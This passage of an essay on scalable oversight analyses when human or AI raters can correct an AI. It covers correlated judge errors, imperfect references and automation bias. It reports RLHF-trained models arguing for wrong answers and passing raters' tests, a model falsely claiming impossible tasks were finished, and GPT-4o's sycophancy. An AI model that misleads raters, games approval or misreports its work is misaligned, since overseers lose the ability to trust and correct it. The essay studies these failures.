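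The counterfactual loop does not do this weighing. If the predictor learns to reject the kinds of changes the first rater objects to, the bank may lose eight good changes for every bad one it avoids. The bank could benefit from the same checks if it used her objections only as a reason to run further tests.

A rater can provide corrective information even if she is right less often than the predictor she checks. The 70% rater provides information to a 95% predictor, while the 95% rater provides none. The claim that a sampled approval corrects the AI only if it is better judged than the prediction it checks is therefore false if "better judged" means "more often right". The rater has to be better on the cases the predictor gets wrong, but that isn't enough, because she could catch every bad change the predictor approved by rejecting everything. Among the changes the predictor approves, her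 catch rate (the share of bad changes she rejects) has to exceed her false alarm rate (the share of good changes she rejects). Her answers can justify overruling the predictor if the ratio of these rates is also high enough to outweigh the odds that an approved change is good and the relative harm of each kind of mistake.

This weakens the thesis in two ways. First, a rater can be worse than the AI at almost everything and still be worth asking if she notices some of what it misses. Second, answers that are each too weak to overrule the AI may overrule it when pooled, if their errors are independent enough. The thesis then narrows to the claim that a rater who misses exactly what the AI misses cannot correct it, however accurate she is otherwise.

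### When the copy agrees with the original

The same problem arises in a different form when a layperson must choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how the layperson should choose, and whether it helps to count how many others take each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a thousand followers repeat the guru's claim, a listener has no more reason to accept it than when the guru stood alone, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

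Goldman demonstrates this with Bayes' rule. Applied to a change that two parties approve, the evidence that it is good depends on how much likelier their approvals are if it is good than if it is bad. This ratio splits into two factors:

P(both approve | good) / P(both approve | bad) = [P(first approves | good) / P(first approves | bad)] × [P(second approves | first approves, good) / P(second approves | first approves, bad)]

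The first factor is what the first opinion was worth alone. The second opinion adds something only if the last factor differs from one. A blind follower always approves when the leader does, so the factor is 1/1. But the follower need not be blind. If he goes along with the leader 80% of the time, or 40%, and does so equally often whether the leader is right or wrong, the factor is still one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". His agreement would count as further evidence if this condition held:

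P(second approves | first approves, good) > P(second approves | first approves, bad)

If the first party is the predictor and the second is the engineer, the condition requires her catch rate on the changes the predictor approves to exceed her false alarm rate, as in the Bayesian example.

Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. The second person can reach the opinion without relying on the first, as two eyewitnesses do, or two scientists with separate experiments. Or the second person can start from the first one's reasons and look for objections that the first never considered. An engineer who replays recorded transfers is checking in the first way. One who reads the AI's case for the change and tries to break it is checking in the second, which can work well even though the AI's opinion came first. In a version of Barnett's exam, Chad copies Beth's answer but then has a 50%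 chance of finding any mistake in it. If the engineer did the same with the predictor's approvals and never objected to a good change, her approval would lower the chance that a change is bad from 5% to about 2.6%. If she double-checked but never changed her mind, the chance would stay at 5%.

Goldman's argument relies on the principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle is "not in general true" and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe her when she predicts a cold day. They have not looked at the sky and may be hopeless at forecasting, but they may be good judges of forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.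 Coady thinks Goldman's calculation wrongly holds the listener's probabilities fixed, since these people's trust could give the listener more confidence in the forecaster. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive.

A small calculation supports Coady on the principle but leaves Goldman's condition intact. Suppose cold and mild days are equally common, and a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). She predicts cold, so a listener should think cold 70% likely. Then the listener hears that a neighbor also expects cold. The neighbor repeats good forecasters and ignores useless ones, so this forecaster must be good, and the listener should now think cold 90% likely. The neighbor's opinion added information even though it depended wholly on the forecaster's.

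But the neighbor does not fit Goldman's formal definition of a reflector. A forecaster who is right is more likely to be a good one, so from the listener's standpoint the neighbor is more likely to have followed her when she is right (64%) than when she is wrong (17%). The neighbor's opinion therefore meets the condition for further evidence, and the example refutes only the looser principle that an opinion taken from someone else can never count.

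Barnett clarifies when Coady's point applies. If the listener already knew that the neighbor had looked into the forecaster's record and trusted her, the neighbor's agreement about today's weather would add nothing. The evidence comes from the neighbor's favorable assessment of the forecaster, which the listener would have even if the neighbor had no opinion about the weather. Similarly, an engineer who approves whatever the AI proposes because its record is good gives the bank some evidence about the AI when the bank first learns of her trust, but later approvals given for the same reason add no further evidence.

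Goldman's argument holds for a predictor trained to copy its rater. The bank chose which engineer the AI would copy; the AI did not compare several engineers' records and pick the best one. The same training would have made it copy a careless engineer just as faithfully. Its agreement with the engineer is therefore not evidence that her judgment is good, and the bank cannot count the AI's prediction and her approval as two opinions in favor of a change.

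The relation between the predictor and the engineer's judgment is not symmetrical. Barnett remarks that an original document can be useful to someone who has a photocopy, but a photocopy is of no use to someone who has the original. The predictor is a copy of the engineer's judgment, so checking with the engineer helps only where the predictor gets that judgment wrong.

Coady's argument could help a different kind of AI, one that learned from several engineers and also from which of their approved changes later failed. It could work out whom to trust on which kind of change, and its decision to follow one engineer would then be evidence of how reliable she is. But it would learn whom to trust from the failures, not from anyone's approval.

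## Many weak ratings or a few good ones

If one engineer's verdicts are poor, the bank could ask several engineers and go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for this in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they vote independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

Combining many weak ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. *Random error* varies from rater to rater. If one engineer is tired and another misreads a line, the rest outvote them. *Systematic error* pushes all the raters the same way. If nobody on the team knows how other banks treat repeated messages, they will all approve the resend change, and so will any new hires who don't know either.

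Suppose each engineer on two panels rejects 70% of bad changes. On the first panel, the engineers err independently. On the second, they share a blind spot. Each rejects 90% of ordinary bad changes but only 10% of those that depend on another bank's systems, which make up a quarter of all bad changes. Since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, the engineers on both panels look equally good individually. The table gives the share of bad changes that a majority of each panel rejects.

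| Engineers | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Blind-spot changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 0.09% |
| 21 | 97% | 75% | 0.0001% |

The second panel's accuracy never exceeds 75%. Within the blind spot, adding raters makes the panel less accurate because the majority outvotes the occasional engineer who notices a problem.

The bank could do better by counting objections instead of following the majority. If engineers object to only 2% of good changes, a panel of 100 will raise about ten objections to a blind-spot change and about two to a good one. That difference is usable, so a large enough panel can make up for even very poor ratings. But if the engineers also object to only 2% of blind-spot changes, no panel size or voting rule will separate the two. The catch rate therefore has to exceed the false alarm rate on each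 kind of change, not just on average.

### Different models, same mistakes

Few banks can have 100 engineers review one change, but any bank can run a dozen language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers call a model that scores other models' work a *judge*. A panel of judges built by different companies looks like a cheap way to get independent opinions.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), then

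effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited panel is worth only five independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. Each model had to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 harder pairs from a safety dataset, the models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

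Ten judges made from five smaller, less accurate models were more independent, with a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. Hossain and colleagues also found that small models shared few errors with leading ones. But a mixed panel of eleven, though more independent, included many weaker judges and did slightly worse on the 400 pairs than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

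The largest measurement of shared errors is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

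Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than random picking predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. Some excess agreement remained, about 17% of the possible maximum for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 9% for the least alike. The correction matters less to the bank than it does for explaining why models err together. Approving a tidy nine-line change with a hidden fault is itself a tempting wrong option, and if every judge approves it, the change goes live whatever the reason for their agreement.

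Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems. Still, no way of choosing among those models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

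Even when at least one judge is right, the majority may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

People seem to be more independent than models, though the evidence is less direct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another and on similar questions, each of which 100 people had also answered. On the main test, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Ten people were worth between 4 and 6 independent judges. But Kohli took the majority answer of the 100 people as correct, so mistakes that most people make did not count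 as errors. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against events. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

### Correcting an average with a few true answers

A few accurate ratings can show how far off a large number of weak ones are. Suppose an automated reviewer approves 94% of 10,000 changes. The bank's testers then pick another 400 changes at random and establish whether each is good. They find that 360 (90%) are good, while the reviewer approved 380 (95%). The reviewer's approval rate is therefore about five percentage points too high, so the bank can lower its estimate of the share of good changes among the 10,000 from 94% to 89%.

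Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Let *s* be 1 if a change is good and 0 if it is bad, and let *s̃* be 1 if the cheap reviewer approves it and 0 if not. With *N* changes that only the reviewer has seen and *n* that the testers have also examined, the estimated share of good changes is

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *s̃ᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*sⱼ* − *s̃ⱼ*)

The first sum runs over the *N* changes and the second over the *n*. On average, the reviewer's approval rate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves the true share. This holds however biased the reviewer is, as long as both samples are random draws from the same work. The variance of the estimate is

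Var(*s̃*)/*N* + Var(*s̃* − *s*)/*n*

More cheap reviews shrink the first term. Only more testing shrinks the second, which is small if the reviewer is usually right.

The method corrects an average but leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. The bank learns that about 11% of its changes are bad, but not which ones. It could repeat the exercise for each kind of change to find out where the reviewer is too generous, but each kind would need its own tests.

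The method also fails if the bank uses the engineer's verdicts in place of the testers' results. Writing *r* for her verdict, the average of the estimate becomes

E[*s̃*] + E[*r*] − E[*s̃*] = E[*r*]

This is her approval rate, so it still includes her bias. If the predictor has already learned to reject everything she would, the corrected estimate is that 100% of the remaining changes are good, and further ratings only narrow the margin of error around that wrong estimate.

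### At best, half the testing

Ratings that are easy to get are useful if they save the bank a lot of testing. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much testing such ratings can save when a language model judges another model's answers. Each answer has a true score of 1 or 0, which is hard to get, and a score of 1 or 0 from the judge, which is easy to get. The aim is to estimate the evaluated model's average true score without bias.

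They proved that the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the true scores and the judge's scores. Even with unlimited cheap scores, no unbiased method that works from the scores alone can make *n* true scores worth more than

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

The optimally weighted version of prediction-powered inference achieves the best result possible, but weak ratings may still add little, as the raters from the previous section show. The one who caught 70% of bad changes but objected to 30% of good ones has a factor of 1.04, so 1,000 tests combined with her verdicts on unlimited further changes would be worth about 1,040 tests. The careful rater, who objected to only 2% of good changes, has a factor of 1.75.

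Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two, so the judge's scores can at best halve the number of true scores needed, however many scores the judge gives. For example, suppose the model fails on 1% of questions. The judge must then be wrong on at least 1% of the answers. At best, it flags every failure along with an equal number of good answers, so half of its flags are false and ρ² is just under one half.

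Dorner and colleagues checked this on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored each model by how often its answers matched the judge's. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses, they used GPT-4 as the judge and treated an expert's preferences as the true scores. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. An expert's preference is still an opinion, so the MT-Bench result measures how well GPT-4 can replace the expert, including any mistakes the expert makes.

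A judge that gives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no did better. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for a somewhat weaker model but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. It also covers human raters, such as the poorly instructed crowdworkers that Dorner and colleagues mention.

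The limit is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 20. The bank can therefore gain more by making its raters much better than by adding raters who are no better than the AI.

### Better models with worse scores

A judge can also be wrong about which of two models is better. Dorner and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no questions and models that are right wherever the judge is right and also on some other questions. If the judge scores these models against its own answers, it ranks them in reverse order of accuracy.

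Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B on the same 80 and 15 more. A model loses a point each time it disagrees with the judge, even when the judge is wrong. A disagrees on 5 questions and scores 95, while B disagrees on 15 and scores 85, although B has 95 right answers and A has only 85.

Real models are rarely strictly better than their judge, so the effect is usually weaker. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge the ten models with the highest MMLU scores on a public leaderboard, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency across many models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they shared some of those models' errors, and underrated more accurate ones.

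This could undo an improvement at the bank. If the predictor learned to expect a rejection for the resend change, the engineer would still approve the change at the next check, the system would record a prediction error, and training would push the predictor back toward approval.

### When the reference test makes the same mistakes

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem, because they often evaluate a new test against an older, unreliable one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem for typhoid. The usual reference test is blood culture, which grows bacteria from a patient's blood. It practically never finds typhoid in someone who doesn't have it, but it misses about half of the people who do.

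They constructed an example in which a new typhoid test has a true sensitivity (the medical term for catch rate) of 80%. Out of 1,000 people, 200 have typhoid. Blood culture finds 100 of them, and the new test finds 160. If the two tests err independently, the new test finds 80 of the 100 patients that culture found, so its apparent sensitivity is also 80%. But both tests may miss the same patients, perhaps those with few bacteria in their blood. If their errors among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the new test finds 96 of the 100 that culture found and 64 of the 100 that culture missed. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, although it still misses 40 patients.

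The general formula takes only a few steps. Among the sick, the chance that both tests are positive is the product of their sensitivities plus the covariance *c* of their results, which is zero if they err independently. Because the reference has no false positives, everyone it finds is sick. Dividing by its sensitivity gives the share of these people that the new test also finds:

apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity + *c* / reference sensitivity

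Here *c* is 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.08, and 0.8 + 0.08/0.5 = 0.96.

Storey and colleagues also combined 16 real comparisons of DNA tests with blood culture and got a sensitivity of 96%. That could mean the DNA tests miss few patients, or that they miss the same patients as culture.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulates an extreme case in which a classifier no better than a coin toss looks fairly good. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are positive and the classifier is wrong on 500. If the reference makes 300 of the same mistakes and no others, the two agree on 800 cases, and the classifier appears to be 80% accurate.

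Correlated errors don't inflate every measure. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) accept that correlated errors raise agreement between two tests, but question whether they must make the new test look better than it is. The typhoid example supports this doubt, since the new test clears 90% of healthy people but appears to clear only 84%, because the 64 patients that it finds and culture misses count as false alarms. When a reference is imperfect, the mistakes it shares with the new test go unnoticed, and the new test's correct results count as errors wherever the reference is wrong. Both happen when the engineer checks the predictor, but because the predictor learned from her verdicts, the mistakes they share probably outnumber the correct predictions she marks wrong.

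### Correcting for known error rates

If the bank knows how often a rater errs, it can try to correct for the errors. Medical statisticians have formulas for this, some of which *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives. But the usual methods assume that the two tests err independently. In simulations for *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, all the correction methods performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

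Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used such a correction to train an AI agent that operates a desktop computer. After each task, a second model looked at the final screenshot, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and gave a verdict of 1 or 0. To measure this evaluator's errors, they set aside a third of their tasks, with true answers, and used the rest for training. They then replaced each verdict with

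(verdict − false approval rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The false approval rate is the share of failed tasks that the evaluator passes. The denominator is the same as in the epidemiologists' formula for the share of bad actions. If the evaluator passes 20% of failures and 90% of successes, the denominator is 0.7, so a pass becomes 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. Successes then score 1 on average and failures score 0. When the evaluator passes successes and failures at similar rates, the denominator is small and the correction magnifies noise.

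With a separate agent for each operating system, the corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent and 5.1 points over training on the raw verdicts. The second gain probably didn't come from repairing the evaluator's mistakes. Within one operating system, all passes earn one corrected reward and all rejections earn another, so the correction never changes which outcomes earn more. An agent that found a way to produce misleading final screens would still earn the reward for a pass, 1.14, each time. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such rescaling makes no difference to this kind of training on average, though it can affect the training's stability in practice.

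As with the epidemiologists' formula, the error rates must be measured on cases similar to those being corrected. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that an evaluator's error rates may vary with the type of task and shift during training as the agent improves and reaches different screens. They suggest measuring the rates separately for each type.

The engineer's overall catch rate of 20% combines mistakes she always catches, like the wrongly rounded fee, with mistakes she never catches, like the resend change. If the bank measured the two kinds separately, for example by planting errors (covered in a later section), it would find that she catches none like the resend change. No formula can correct her verdicts on those, so the testers' time is most useful there.

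## Why raters approve actions they cannot judge

The engineer approves the resend change because she doesn't know how other banks' systems treat repeated messages. This is a *false approval*, an approval of a bad action. Missing knowledge is the simplest cause, and the bank could fix it by hiring someone who has that knowledge, but well-informed raters give false approvals too.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the kind of work where this is most likely. It calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People rarely misjudge whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. But on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", human judgment is systematically flawed.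 The paper's main example is deciding whether a large body of experiments shows that a new AI is safe. At the bank, checking whether a fee follows the price list is a crisp task. Judging whether the payment software could run over a holiday weekend with nobody on call is a fuzzy one, and a confident "yes" from the engineer might be weak evidence.

Even experts can be wrong about such questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in a luminiferous ether, a medium that carries light.

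### Seeing only part of the action

A rater can judge only what she is shown. In Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment, a model graded a computer-using agent from its final screenshot, so it could not detect earlier damage that the screenshot didn't show. Similarly, the engineer sees nine lines of code but not the receiving bank's system.

AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps on their own, make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on the people who supervise them. A supervisor would have to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other agents, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. She therefore has to rely on summaries, and agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or leave out failures. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding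 tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. A rater who saw only the report and didn't know that the task was impossible would probably have approved the work.

Raters do much better when they can compare the AI's statements with a record. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with a language model and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements. The cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, and they made fewer errors with the model than without it. They often called the hallucinations mild. In one, the model assumed the patient's sex, and in another it described a feature that the heart scan report didn't mention. A doctor with the patient's file can check both in a minute. But because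 the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any hallucinations they all missed.

### Reading the AI's answer first

An engineer who reads the system's prediction before reading the change may favor that prediction, which is why Dai wanted to keep the system's output from influencing the label. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Much of the controlled evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can choose scans with a known diagnosis and show readers a wrong AI answer on some of them.

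In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists with little, moderate and long experience an AI's suggested scores for mammograms. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes, so at least part of the problem was that they didn't examine the cancers properly. An engineer who trusts a 97% estimate might skim in the same way.

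Long experience can protect raters from deferring to a wrong AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% after seeing the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The groups were small, with 30 readings in each condition, and an expert can check the AI's marks by looking at the blood vessels. Experience may help less when raters can't check the output themselves. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help,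 and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, feedback from a correct AI raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while feedback from a wrong one lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the average effect would be

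0.95 × 13.4 − 0.05 × 4.8 ≈ +12.5 points

A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But the bank runs checks to find the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong, and the rater has become worse at judging those cases. The bank can easily avoid some of this by hiding the predictor's estimate until the engineer has recorded her verdict.

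### Training toward whatever the rater accepts

Hiding the estimate doesn't help if training has fitted the actions themselves to the rater's blind spots. One participant in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* calls this adverse selection. Training makes misleading outputs rarer if they resemble ones a person caught and more common if they resemble ones that fooled the person, whether or not the AI intends this.

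Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the mistakes left after review are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A toy model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the AI makes 120 kinds of bad change, 100 obvious and 20 obscure. The engineer rejects the obvious kinds 90% of the time and the obscure kinds 10% of the time. In each round, she reviews one change of every kind, and the AI then stops proposing the kinds she rejected.

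| Rounds of training | Obvious kinds left | Obscure kinds left | Catch rate on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 15 | 11% |

The training removes almost nine-tenths of the bad kinds of change. But a reviewer who used to catch three in four bad changes now catches about one in ten.

Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, while reviewers look for the kinds of mistakes people make. An AI that writes a test for hidden scheming in another AI might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but don't measure how often such mistakes happen. Strangeness could also make a mistake easier to spot. Training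 on approval would tend to remove the strange mistakes that people notice and leave the ones that look ordinary.

In the toy model, the AI only drops bad actions. Training can also make bad actions more convincing, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model does much the same job as the predictor.

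One task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a question and two possible answers. The language model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per item to decide whether the answer was correct. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the language model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. Similar raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. A full set averaging 34 tests determined whether a program was actually correct.

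| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The false approval rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had just two answers, so both versions of the model argued for the same wrong one, and only their arguments differed. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Its faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, a trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but all of the rater's own, while the untrained model's program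 passed 58% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

With the first reward model, the raters ended up wrong about 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. If half of the model's answers were right, the raters were by then objecting to right answers more often than to wrong ones, so an objection was evidence that the answer was right.

### What the reward model could not see

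Later work weakens this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without access to the story. The language model received only the opening few hundred tokens, which were not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. Neither model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

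Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the rewards no longer rose at the expense of the truth. They blame the missing passages for the original result. But when they took the passages away again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the rewards still didn't rise at the expense of the truth. So the missing passages explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but the older model or some other detail of the setup must have contributed to the rewards rising at the expense of the truth.

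They didn't rerun the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues still showed that training on badly informed approval can make people worse at spotting mistakes, but their numbers are a poor guide to how much ordinary training does this. The rerun also supports the argument about corrective information, because training on approval made the model more accurate once the stand-in for the rater could see what it was judging.

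This also helps explain Yudkowsky's extreme case, in which the rater would say "yes" to a plan that kills her. A person approves a plan as she understands it, so a powerful AI that searches many plans for the highest rating is likely to find plans whose harm she does not see. In an example from the dialogue about biased ratings, an AI trained on ratings of a few snapshots of the world would arrange those scenes perfectly and neglect everything else. The other participant objected that training punishes obviously harmful plans from the start, so an AI might learn to avoid hurting people long before it has a detailed model of its raters. The two did not settle this, but they agreed that omniscient raters would remove most of the problem and that raters who know everything the AI knows might be enough.

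### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

Training on approval has also gone wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found it sycophantic. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update, which had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company's standard tests mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who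 tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings despite the testers' unease. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said the release was "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating how the reply feels now and can't yet know how the advice will turn out.

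The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is any good. The testers knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, so their unease was more likely to contain new information. But OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and without that false alarm rate nobody can calculate how much weight their doubts deserved.

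### Tired and hurried raters

Christiano's loop lets a person spend hours on each check, but most real approvals get far less time. Wen and colleagues gave all their evaluators the same time limits, so their study can't show how much difference more time would make. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A rater who has all the evidence but too little time to read it is in nearly the same position as one who can see only part of it.

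Repetition has a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people whose coding agents keep asking for permission. After enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests, as the engineer does with overnight changes. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and users' own accounts, so it establishes that the shortcuts are common but doesn't measure how many bad actions they let through.

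The loop avoids approval fatigue because it requires only one careful review a day, but it may leave the rater out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when they have to step in. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI help fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The researchers only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. Even so, it is a reason to doubt Christiano's view that keeping the operator in practice is a very weak requirement. An engineer who no longer writes or reviews payment code, apart from one check a day, may slowly lose the skill that the check depends on.

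### Rejecting whatever one cannot judge

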